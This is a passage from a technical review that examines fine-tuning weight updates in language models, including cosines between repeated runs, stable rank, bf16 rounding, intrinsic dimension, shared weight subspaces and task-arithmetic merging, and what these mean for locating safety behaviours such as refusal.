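| Second real run and swapped control | not reported | 0.001 | 16% |

Overlap ignores sign, so it barely distinguishes a real repeat from the control. The cosine does distinguish them.

It is less clear whether the cosine reflects a general preference or the roughly 1,600 particular examples that the real runs share. The fairest comparison is between the second real run's cosine with the first real run (0.084) and its cosine with the control (0.001), since 16% of the pairs are shared in both cases. But the control reverses about half of those shared pairs, so their contributions roughly cancel, whereas they add up between the two real runs. By the simple sum above, the 16% overlap alone could produce a cosine of 0.16, which is more than the 0.084 measured. Two real runs on entirely separate pairs would settle the question.

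The value of 0.040 is also hard to interpret. At the start of training, swapping a pair exactly reverses its gradient, so the swapped and unswapped halves should cancel and leave a cosine near zero with the real run. The 0.040 may come from something that does not depend on the labels, or the cancellation may fail as training proceeds. One control on one model is not enough to tell which.

### Counting the directions in an update

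Other researchers have looked for a sign of alignment in the rank of an update, meaning the number of independent directions it uses. Almost every real update strictly has full rank, so they use measures that give little or no weight to weak directions. One counts the singular directions that are at least 1% as strong as the strongest. Another, stable rank, divides the squared length of the update by the square of its largest singular value. An update with ten equally strong directions has a stable rank of 10, but if one direction is much stronger than the rest, the stable rank is close to 1.

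Altaf reports both as a share of the largest possible value. For Qwen2.5-0.5B they are:

| Update | Directions above 1% of the strongest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% |
| Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| Code | 97.5% | 9.4% |
| Shuffled words | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| DPO, half swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% |

Fine-tuning looks almost like noise by the count, but the instruction update is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Both results fit because the update has a few strong directions, while most of its squared length is spread across a long tail of weak ones.

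Neither measure distinguishes alignment training from other training. Instruction updates are about as concentrated as Wikipedia and code updates on Qwen and fall between them on SmolLM2, while scrambled text produces the most concentrated updates on both models. The difference between the two OLMo checkpoints that did not share an initialisation had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% of the genuine instruction update. A concentrated update is therefore weak evidence that a compact safety mechanism exists.

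The rank of the full weights is even less informative. Timber, a paper that introduced an editing method of the same name, found that post-training hardly changes the effective rank of a model's weights and concluded that post-training is superficial. Altaf tested this argument with the random updates that, as described earlier, ruined Qwen3-0.6B's performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Those updates changed the effective rank by only about 0.5%, compared with 0.13% for the real update. The damaged models often ran out of space before answering, but even their finished answers were right only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 63% for the original model.

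A random update is also nearly perpendicular to almost any update that training could produce. Its effect on GSM8K shows that being perpendicular to a useful update does not make a change harmless, at least at this size.

Timber shrinks the weak directions of an update and keeps the strong ones, using the effective rank as the cut-off. On Qwen3-0.6B, this left 98.9% of the update's squared length unchanged and had no measurable effect on GSM8K accuracy. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised GSM8K accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, shrinking the whole update by the same amount seemed to lower accuracy by about three points, though the uncertainty was as large as the effect. In these tests, the size of the update mattered more than which directions were selected by rank.

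### When rounding erases an update

Most developers publish weights in bf16, a number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. If each training step moves it by 0.000001, that takes about 80 steps in the same direction, and the steps add up only if the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weight.

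In an early round of runs, Altaf stored the weights in bf16. Between 77% and 98% of them never changed, and the measured updates were artefacts of rounding. The reported runs kept 32-bit weights, and at most one weight in about 100,000 stayed the same.

That remedy is not available for published checkpoints. In OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the weights have the same stored value before and after the DPO stage, and 52% before and after the reinforcement learning stage. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO update, and 3% in the reinforcement learning update, are stronger than rounding alone could produce. Rounding can also lower the cosine between two updates when the runs agree mainly in many tiny weight changes and differ in a few large ones, because it erases the tiny changes and keeps the large ones.

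### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers a question several times, a scoring rule or another model grades the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. RL usually changes the weights much less than SFT does, so rounding affects RL updates more.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, counted unchanged weights in published models, treating any change below 0.00001 as zero. In models with 7 billion parameters, 47% to 86% of the weights were unchanged after RL and 2% to 22% after SFT. RL and SFT differed less clearly in models with 1.5 billion parameters, where 60% of the weights were unchanged in one SFT model and 70% to 77% in the RL models.

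*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that low precision amplifies this sparsity but does not cause the underlying bias. RL changes the weights that matter most to a matrix's strongest singular directions less often than chance would predict, and excluding small weights from the comparison strengthens the effect. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that runs with different seeds, data or algorithms tend to change the same weights, with overlap well above the random baseline. Rounding alone could produce some of that overlap, because the threshold for registering a change is proportional to the weight's size, so small weights cross it more easily in every run.

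Sparsity does not explain small cosines. If two updates each change a random quarter of the weights, the standard deviation of their cosine expected by chance stays at 1/√n. If they change the same quarter, the standard deviation doubles, because only n/4 entries can contribute. Two updates can therefore change mostly the same weights and still be nearly perpendicular if the signs and sizes of the changes differ.

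Wu and colleagues found this near-orthogonality between public RL models for mathematics. They compared one pair at 1.5 billion parameters and another at 7 billion, and the cosine between updates was near zero in almost every layer. They conclude that each model reinforced its own "orthogonal circuit shortcuts for the same task", but a cosine cannot identify a circuit. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the seed, because the models came from separate projects and the 7-billion pair used different RL algorithms.

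*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers an explanation that does not require separate mechanisms. In this explanation, the gradient for each answer consists of a part μ that all tasks share and a part specific to that answer. SFT averages the gradients, so μ remains and the updates for different tasks have a part in common. These RL methods weight each answer by how far its score is above or below the average for that question. If two of four answers are right, the weights are +½, +½, −½ and −½. These add up to zero, so μ cancels and only the individual parts remain.

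The same argument applies to DPO, which subtracts the gradient of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. It may help explain why DPO and SFT updates are so often nearly perpendicular. But it relies on a large shared part. The instruction, Wikipedia and code updates in Altaf's experiments had cosines of at most 0.006, so little of any shared part was left by the end of training.

Nikolich and colleagues compared training methods under more controlled conditions, using LoRA on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With the same seed, SFT on all the worked solutions and SFT on only the correct ones gave updates with a cosine above 0.97. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method of the kind just described, gave an update with a cosine of about 0.74 to the SFT update when trained on the same fixed solutions. When the model generated its own solutions, the cosine fell to 0.025.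 The researchers attribute the drop to the change in data, although this run also used fewer steps and a lower learning rate.

Changing routine training settings also changed the direction of the updates. Two SFT runs with a tenfold difference in learning rate had a cosine of about 0.55. Changing the seed gave an even lower cosine, so it rotated the update more than several changes of loss function did. The updates from GRPO and a related method, both using the model's own solutions, were slightly opposed, with a cosine of −0.16. Their GSM8K scores were 93.7% and 93.3%, against 94.0% before training, so we can't tell from the angle or the scores whether the two runs learned the same thing.

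### Updates from successive stages

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so the angle between two updates depends largely on which weights we subtract to calculate them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then information search, then customer service for an online shop, and finally following precise instructions. They measured each stage's update from the original base model. The updates after the shop and instruction stages had a cosine of 0.98. The search update had a cosine of about 0.57 with each of them, and the mathematics update only about 0.08.

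The last update contains everything the earlier stages did plus one more step, so these figures do not show that serving customers resembles following instructions. If that step is perpendicular to the total before it, a cosine of 0.98 means the step is about a fifth as long as that total. Wang and colleagues make the same point, then isolate the RL part of each stage by subtracting the weights that part started from. The cosines between these increments are at most 0.004 in absolute value.

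They take this as a sign that each task has an essentially independent direction. The measurement shows that the increments have almost no common direction, but there is no same-task comparison to show how high the cosine could be. If a second RL run on mathematics from the same checkpoint also had a cosine of 0.004 with the first, we could learn nothing from the figure about the difference between mathematics and search. The increments also start from different checkpoints, so they lack the shared initial gradient that can align two runs from the same start.

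Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, studied 12 cases of RL after SFT in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They expressed the SFT and RL updates in the singular directions of the original weights and compared the parts that connect one input direction to a different output direction. The cosines were small, but 9 of the 12 differed from an isotropic baseline matched to the matrix shapes. Of those nine, six were negative and three were positive. The researchers interpret the negative values as RL undoing a little of what SFT had done.

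A negative value can also come from rounding error. The SFT checkpoint appears in both differences with opposite signs, so if RL began from a more precise copy than the published one, the rounding error in the published copy would push the cosine below zero. The isotropic baseline does not account for this error or for directions common to all fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues also report that SFT and RL updates agree more when both start from the base model, and are nearly identical in one 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 case. That case needs checking because its RL update is about 8% of the size of the weights, whereas four other RL updates from a base model are between 0.1% and 0.5%. The only other such update near 8% also comes from a Qwen3 model, and Altaf measured 8.4% for the official post-training of Qwen3-8B. The SFT and RL runs in the 14-billion-parameter case may both have started from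 the officially post-trained model. If so, subtracting the base model's weights would leave a large shared part in both updates that neither run had learned.

### Whether repeated runs share a mechanism

These measurements show that updates from repeated runs of one objective can be nearly perpendicular, so a small cosine alone cannot establish that two runs use different mechanisms. The repeated runs may also have built different mechanisms, though, and the small cosines between them would then be accurate evidence of a difference.

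To answer the objection, we need a pair of nearly perpendicular updates that other evidence shows to have the same mechanism. The best candidate is the pair of SFT runs that Nikolich and colleagues trained with different seeds. The cosine between their updates was as low as 0.07, but their strongest output directions were nearly identical, and the midpoint between the runs had almost the same loss as the runs themselves. Not all fine-tunes of that model share these output directions, since the agreement between SFT and DPO was only 0.11.

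The midpoint test suggests that the two runs share a mechanism, but doesn't prove it. If the updates are small enough that their effects simply add, half of one mechanism plus half of another could also keep the loss low. The agreement in output directions is harder to explain if the mechanisms are entirely separate, although two runs could compute the same output signal from different inputs.

In vision models, too, weight updates with low cosine similarity can have similar effects. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tuned models that match images to text with low-rank updates, on satellite images and on textures. Across 18 pairs of runs that differed in seed, the updates had cosines of 0.14 to 0.24, but the changes in how strongly the models matched each image to each text prompt had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. The brain-prediction models in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for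 Brain Encoding* showed the same contrast. These results show that the updates have similar effects, but not that they work by a similar mechanism, because different internal computations can produce the same output.

All three examples use low-rank updates, whose random starting matrices can reduce the cosine without changing what the model learns, so the objection is harder to dismiss for full fine-tuning. Altaf compared the weights of repeated runs but did not transplant or remove components to test whether the runs worked the same way. RL is another open case. Wu and colleagues found that merging two RL models for mathematics lowered their accuracy, while merging two SFT models raised it, which is compatible with different mechanisms.

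Even if the objection is right about full fine-tuning, it undermines the usual argument from angles. If two runs on Wikipedia text build different mechanisms, then a difference in mechanism between a refusal run and a misalignment run would not show that refusal and misalignment are separate kinds of behaviour inside the model. Researchers would still have to show that runs with different objectives differ more than repeated runs with the same objective.

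The evidence for making that comparison is thin. Altaf's models have at most half a billion parameters, and each repeated condition has two runs, which give only one cosine. Five runs would give ten cosines and some idea of how much they vary. In larger models, Nikolich and colleagues used two seeds at 4 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated stages at 8 billion. The only controlled alignment data in these experiments are general instructions and one set of preference pairs, so the experiments provide no seed-to-seed ceiling for refusal or emergent misalignment.

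## Low intrinsic dimension and subspaces shared across fine-tunes

Researchers can often get most of the benefit of fine-tuning a large model by training only a few hundred numbers. The experiment behind this finding supports the conclusion that a task has a vast number of solutions in different directions in the weights. If every fine-tune for a task had to use the same few directions, the nearly perpendicular repeats in Altaf's experiments would be hard to explain.

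### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the experiment. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the starting weights θ₀, a list of D numbers.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D, and freeze it too.
3. Set the weights to θ = θ₀ + Pz, where z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero, and train only z.
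4. Repeat with larger values of d until the model reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

The smallest d that succeeds is the intrinsic dimension. Every weight can still move, but only in the d combinations that P allows.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with 1,000 weights, of which the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave 990 directions in which the weights can move without violating any constraint. As expected, training first succeeds when d reaches 10. In a simple problem like this, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of constraints.

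For real networks the researchers found these values:

| Network and task | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 199,210 | 750 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 44,426 | 290 |
| Convolutional, digits with rearranged pixels | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Fully connected, small colour photographs | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Fully connected, digits with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |

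A convolutional network relies on local patterns, so it loses its advantage when the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the network as well as the task. Random labels have no pattern to learn, and memorising them took 3.8 trained numbers per label. Across 20 fully connected networks for the digit task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so almost every extra weight added a free direction.

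Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. On a paraphrase recognition task with about 3,700 training examples, the intrinsic dimension was 1,608 for BERT-Base and 207 for the larger RoBERTa-Large. On a duplicate question task with about 363,000 examples, it was 8,030 for BERT-Base and 774 for RoBERTa-Large. These figures come from a variant that also learns how strongly to change each layer. Without this addition, RoBERTa-Large's intrinsic dimension on the paraphrase task was 322.

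Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout pretraining and was higher for harder tasks. Larger published models tended to have lower values, although their training also differed. They interpret pretraining as learning a compressed language for tasks, in which a new task takes only a short description.

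The 90% threshold makes some of these numbers look smaller than they should. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. On a task with two equally common answers, where guessing scores 50%, reaching that target takes only 76% of the improvement over guessing. The problem is worse for a behaviour the starting model already has. If a model refuses 85% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 94% afterwards, it already meets the target of 84.6% before any training, so the intrinsic dimension of the extra refusal training would be zero.

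### Recent tests on larger models

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised training reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts, and needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match reinforcement learning. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models.

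The size of the gain depends on the evaluation. In a second experiment, the same 7-billion-parameter model was trained on harder problems. Its GSM8K score rose from a baseline of 88.2%, taken from earlier work, to 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. The gains were larger on harder mathematics tests. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

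TinyLoRA, the method that trains these 13 numbers, changes each matrix only along its strongest singular directions, with random mixing between them, and can share the trained numbers across many matrices. Because this subspace is not fully random, the 13 numbers are not an intrinsic dimension in Li's sense. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a 2026 paper on reasoning tasks, also replaces the random projection. It uses ordinary LoRA because projections over all the weights are hard to optimise in larger models.

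The measured value also depends on how well the optimiser searches the subspace. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that a random subspace may contain a solution that training misses at a particular learning rate. In its tests on small networks, sparse subspaces chosen using the data often needed fewer trained parameters than random ones. A low value is therefore good evidence that solutions are plentiful, but the value may be high only because training missed solutions that exist.

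*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) builds on Larsen and colleagues' earlier geometric explanation of why such small subspaces work. Near a solution, the loss typically rises steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. A random subspace has to be large enough for training to match a solution closely along the steep directions, but not along the flat ones. The required size also depends on how far the starting weights are from a solution and on whether that distance lies along steep or flat directions.

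### Many small subspaces, many solutions

Li and colleagues ran each setting three times in their sweep of 20 networks and found that the choice of random projection made little difference. This suggests that finding a good solution in a random subspace of 750 dimensions does not depend on a lucky draw. Two small random subspaces of a large space have no direction in common, so the solutions in them must be different weight changes, and usually nearly perpendicular ones. A low intrinsic dimension therefore implies that a task has many nearly perpendicular solutions, but not that they all share one dominant direction.

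In the problem with ten sums, suppose two runs start from the same 1,000 weights and each trains in its own random 20-dimensional subspace. Both must change the ten sums by the same amounts, so both updates contain the same component, u*. The rest of each update lies in the 990 free directions and depends on which subspace was drawn. If gradient descent starts from z = 0, this free part has roughly a hundred times the squared length of u*. The expected cosine between the two updates is then about 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. We could not distinguish this from chance using a single pair of runs, even though both solved the same problem by changing the same ten sums.

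Training all 1,000 weights instead makes every run from the same start end at u*, with a cosine of 1 between runs, because the gradient of the squared error points only along the ten constraint directions. The many-solutions argument shows that perpendicular solutions exist, but something still has to push ordinary training towards different ones. In LoRA, the random A matrix can do this, much as P does in this example. In Altaf's full fine-tuning runs, different data samples may have pushed the weights along different flat directions.

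Random projections can hide an identical training signal even more thoroughly than LoRA's random A matrices do. RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights. If two runs receive the same gradient and each takes one step in its own random 207-dimensional subspace, the expected cosine between their updates is 207 divided by 355 million, or about 0.0000006. The cosine between two random updates has a standard deviation of 0.00005, nearly a hundred times larger.

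*Neural Thickets* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that useful models are so common around large pretrained ones that randomly changing the weights often produces one. The method draws many random perturbations, keeps those that score best on a task, and takes a majority vote among the resulting models. It was competitive with standard post-training methods, including GRPO. Since random perturbations are nearly perpendicular to one another, this looks like direct evidence of many perpendicular solutions.

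However, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, attributing the gains to generating varied answers, selecting among them and voting. The researchers reproduced the gains, then froze every weight and added only a random bias to the model's scores for each possible next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as perturbing the weights.

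Testing perturbations individually is more informative than testing their combined vote. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports drawing 300 perturbations for each of 18 models and keeping the 20 that scored best on a selection set. On separate GSM8K problems, 12 of the 18 models improved with at least one of their 20 perturbations, but on average only a fifth of the 20 helped. The random-subspace experiments are stronger evidence that many solutions exist, because they train a single model within each subspace, without voting.

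### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

Training could still favour a small part of the weight space, even if many solutions exist. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) that networks with the same architecture converge on shared low-dimensional subspaces, largely regardless of task, data or initialisation. They analysed over 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models.

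For the Mistral adapters, the method works on one layer at a time and treats the A and B factors separately. Each adapter has rank 16, so each factor contributes 16 vectors. The researchers stack the vectors from all 500 adapters, which gives 8,000 rows, and subtract the average row. They then use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the remaining variation, and report that 16 or fewer are enough in every layer.

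They then projected models onto the shared subspace, discarding everything outside it:

| Models | Score before projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers used to find the subspace | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Five other vision transformers | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Mistral adapters for nine other tasks, subspace from 50 adapters | 73.7 | 55.8 |
| The same, subspace from 250 adapters | 73.7 | 71.9 |
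| The same, subspace from 450 adapters | 73.7 | 72.3 |

The Mistral scores measure how closely the model's wording matches reference answers. Projecting the adapters onto the strongest of the leftover directions gave much worse results, so the choice of subspace matters. Results also improved greatly when the number of adapters rose from 50 to 250. Fifty adapters supply 800 vectors per factor and layer, which should be plenty to locate 16 directions if every adapter kept closely to them. The improvement therefore suggests that the subspace that preserves performance has more than 16 dimensions, or that the estimates are very noisy.

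Projecting unseen models onto the shared subspace is a more demanding test than training new models inside it, because a small random subspace would preserve almost none of an existing update but may still be enough to train a new one. Kaushik and colleagues froze the shared directions for RoBERTa-Base, trained only the coefficients, and scored an average of 84.0 on six language tasks, compared with 83.7 for LoRA. But Aghajanyan and colleagues had already reached 90% of full performance on one of these tasks by training 896 numbers for the same model in a nearly random subspace. Showing that the shared directions are special for training would require comparing them with a random subspace of the same size.

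### Shared habits and shared starting weights

The main plots compare the observed concentration with a baseline in which models learn independent directions. This comparison can't show why the directions are shared, and several possible explanations are unrelated to what the models learned.

A shared random seed could explain the 16 dominant directions that Kaushik and colleagues report across 500 Mistral adapters. The resemblance that Ban and Ji found between A matrices came from a shared seed. If one training script had produced all 500 adapters with the same seed, their 8,000 A vectors would cluster around the same 16 starting vectors, and the analysis would find about 16 dominant directions whatever the tasks were. Repeating the analysis on adapters with separate seeds would test this.

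The B matrices start at zero, so a shared seed can't align them as directly. Ban and Ji also have evidence that B carries transferable knowledge. They trained eight copies of a model, each on a different language task, and let the copies pool either A or B, but not both. The average score across tasks was 66.3 when they pooled B and 44.3 when they pooled A. Common output directions can therefore be useful across tasks, which fits the moderate overlap Altaf found between unrelated fine-tunes.

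A related difficulty is that Kaushik and colleagues analyse the stored factors, and they acknowledge that many pairs of factors give the same update. Their result therefore describes the LoRA factors that training tends to produce. It does not establish a property of the update itself, the product BA, though the same analysis could be run on BA.

For full models, the problem is the shared starting point. The algorithm subtracts the same average row from every row of a matrix but does not subtract the average model. If the models are fine-tunes of one checkpoint, most of that checkpoint stays in the data. In the instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured, the updates were 1% to 13% of the length of the weights, or 0.01% to 1.7% of the squared length. A subspace that captures 95% of the variation in such weights could miss the updates entirely. Kaushik and colleagues note that subtracting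 the average model would remove the shared starting point, and that their algorithm does not do this.

Their networks trained from scratch avoid that problem. The researchers took nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained on a different dataset from its own random start, and projected five of them, one at a time, onto a subspace computed from the other eight. The five averaged 77.9% accuracy after projection, compared with 81.0% before. But this is a different kind of subspace. The method treats each 3 × 3 filter as a list of nine numbers and looks for patterns that recur among filters, so the shared space has at most nine dimensions for those layers. Each model keeps its own coefficients for every filter, which came to between 1.3 and 2.1 million per model in a related experiment on three of the datasets. The networks use similar small visual patterns, but this does not mean that their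 weights as a whole lie in a small common space.

Kaushik and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, researchers can estimate a shared subspace more accurately as they add tasks, but they do not prove that a low-dimensional one exists. They leave experiments that isolate each factor for future work. The evidence so far supports recurring structure within an architecture but does not show how much of that structure fine-tuning creates.

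### How small a shared space the cosines allow

The angles between updates give an independent check on these claims. If updates are spread evenly over a shared space of K dimensions, the rest of the weight space makes no difference, and the earlier formula for random vectors applies with K in place of n:

typical cosine = 1/√K

This gives a typical cosine of 0.1 for K = 100 and 0.01 for K = 10,000. Conversely, a typical cosine of c implies K = 1/c². Updates that use some directions more than others have larger cosines on average, so for independent updates K is at least 1/c². Small cosines therefore rule out a very small shared space.

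"Typical" here means the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared cosine. The ordinary mean doesn't work because positive and negative cosines cancel. Suppose half of a large set of updates point one way along a single line and half point the other way. Every cosine is 1 or −1, so the root mean square is 1 and K is correctly 1. The mean cosine is about 0, which might suggest a space with very many dimensions. If all the updates share a common part, researchers can subtract the average update first to estimate the dimension of what remains.

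The calculation also needs many updates. Four updates can be exactly perpendicular in a space of only four dimensions, so four small cosines prove very little unless we assume that the updates are random draws. With N updates and fewer than N dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. However we arrange them, the mean squared cosine over all pairs is at least

(N − K) / (K(N − 1))

For 500 updates in 16 dimensions, this gives a root mean square of at least 0.25. If the 500 Mistral updates lay in a shared 16-dimensional space, many of them would have to be visibly aligned with one another.

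K can be much larger than the 16 directions in the Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis, because those are directions on one side of a matrix and each model combines them in its own way. Suppose every update to a matrix used the same 16 input directions and the same 16 output directions. Each update could still connect any input direction to any output direction with any strength, which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 free numbers and a typical cosine of 0.06. Across the 168 such matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, K would be 43,008 and the typical cosine would be 0.005.

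Altaf's updates from unrelated datasets had cosines of 0.002 to 0.006 on this model. Cosines that small would be normal even if all fine-tuning used the same 16 input and 16 output directions in every matrix, a shared space with only 43,008 of the model's 358 million dimensions (about 0.012%). These updates didn't share all their directions, since their strongest output directions overlapped only partly.

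The 150 document updates in *Mostly Reading* allow a similar estimate. Their mean cosine was 0.0066. If the root mean square cosine is close to that and the updates are independent draws, any space that contains them has at least about 23,000 dimensions. Without assuming independence, the bound falls to about 150, the number of updates.

### Storing a safety behaviour in a few numbers

None of these experiments measured the intrinsic dimension of refusal or emergent misalignment. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics. They suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed the style of their answers, for instance by making them longer. Refusal could work in a similar way if the starting model can already recognise harmful requests. But supervised training needed far more trainable parameters than RL, so results from one method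 may not apply to refusal trained with the other.

Suppose refusal had an intrinsic dimension of 200 in some model. A developer could then store the refusal training as 200 numbers and a random seed, in less than a kilobyte, and anyone with the starting weights could rebuild the update. But a different seed would give different numbers and an almost perpendicular update that worked just as well, so refusal would not be located in 200 particular directions.

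The problem with ten sums shows why this matters for protecting or removing a behaviour. Suppose a developer blocks all future changes within the first run's 20-dimensional subspace. Changes in the other 980 directions could still alter every sum. Blocking the ten constraint directions would fully protect the sums. But they account for only about 1% of the squared length of either run's update, so they would not stand out in a ranking of its strongest directions. To find them, the developer has to measure which weight changes affect the sums.

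Removal is easier in this example. Subtracting the first run's update from the second run's model returns every sum to its starting value, even though the two updates are almost perpendicular, because both contain u*, which cancels, and their remaining components do not affect the sums. In a real network, those remaining components can do damage, as the random updates did to Qwen3-0.6B, and the directions that affect a behaviour can shift as the weights change. A small set of safety-relevant directions could therefore exist even when separate safety updates are nearly perpendicular, but a developer could not locate those directions just by knowing that the intrinsic dimension is low.

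## Merging experiments: whether orthogonal updates leave each other alone

In the problem with ten sums, subtracting one run's update undid another run's work, although the two updates were almost perpendicular. In merging experiments on real networks, researchers add several updates to one starting model, or subtract them from it, and measure how the result behaves. Near-orthogonality is a common explanation for why merging works, so these experiments test fairly directly whether adding or subtracting one update changes the behaviour produced by another that is perpendicular to it.

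### Adding and subtracting updates

Task arithmetic builds a new model from the starting weights θ₀ and the fine-tuning updates τ₁, τ₂ and so on:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Researchers usually choose each scaling factor λ using held-out data. Adding a single update with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. Researchers use a negative λ to subtract an update, hoping to remove what the model learned in that fine-tuning.

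Ilharco and colleagues merged fine-tuning updates for eight image datasets in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Merges of two updates kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on a single dataset, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The largest cosines were among the updates for three digit-reading datasets and between the updates for two sets of satellite photographs. The overlap among the digit updates could be useful, since adding the update for handwritten digits also improved accuracy on house numbers.

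Subtracting updates also worked. In the largest CLIP model, subtracting a dataset's update lowered accuracy on that dataset from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random update matched to the original's size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but lowered accuracy on the target dataset only to 60.9%.

The experiment closest to alignment used GPT-2 Large, an early language model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. They subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random update of the same size changed neither figure. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left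 1.8% of outputs toxic.

The original model had never received the toxic fine-tuning, so subtracting the update must have suppressed toxicity that was already there. The update therefore acted at least partly on something the original model used, perhaps a shared internal mechanism for producing toxic text or just the probability of certain words.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined what a perfect merge would look like. Take two tasks, A and B, whose inputs do not overlap, and write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x. The model is weight disentangled if, for the scales in use,

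- on A's inputs, the merged model gives the same output as the model with A's update alone;
- on B's inputs, it gives the same output as the model with B's update alone;
- on all other inputs, it gives the same output as the original model.

The definition does not involve angles. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from it by taking the share of A's inputs whose predicted class changes when B's update is added, then adding the corresponding share for B. This disentanglement error runs from 0 to 2. For CLIP, it was small when both scales were small and grew once they exceeded 1.

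Randomly initialised networks did not have the property, so it must arise during pretraining. Because pretraining does not change the number of weights, the high dimension of the weight space cannot be what makes merging work.

Another possible explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves like its first-order approximation,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x)·τ

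where ∇f(x) records how the output on x responds to a small change in each weight. In this linearised model the effects of different updates simply add up. The researchers inserted ordinary updates into the linearised model, and also trained the linearised model directly. For the smallest CLIP model, which scored 48.4% on the eight datasets before fine-tuning, the results were:

| Updates and model | Accuracy with all eight added | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Target accuracy after subtraction |
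|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates, ordinary model | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary updates, linearised model | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Linearised training, linearised model | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

Ordinary updates lost 14 points of accuracy in the linearised model, so ordinary merging relies on the non-linear part of the network. Training in the linearised model still gave the best merges. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports that a penalty based on the curvature of the loss reduces the disentanglement error further.

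Merging lost about 15% of single-task accuracy even with linearised training, where the updates' effects added up exactly. Additive effects can still interfere because task B's update can change the model's outputs on task A's inputs.

Weight disentanglement is a hard standard for alignment behaviours to meet because it assumes that each task has its own inputs, whereas refusal and helpfulness both apply to nearly every prompt. In emergent misalignment, a single update violates the third condition, because training on insecure code changes answers to questions unrelated to code.

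### What the cosine leaves out

The first-order approximation shows what interference depends on. If a model already contains A's update, adding B's changes its output on one of A's inputs by about

∇f(x)·τ_B

This expression does not contain the product τ_A·τ_B. B's update is harmless to A if it is perpendicular to ∇f(x) for A's inputs, whatever its angle to A's update.

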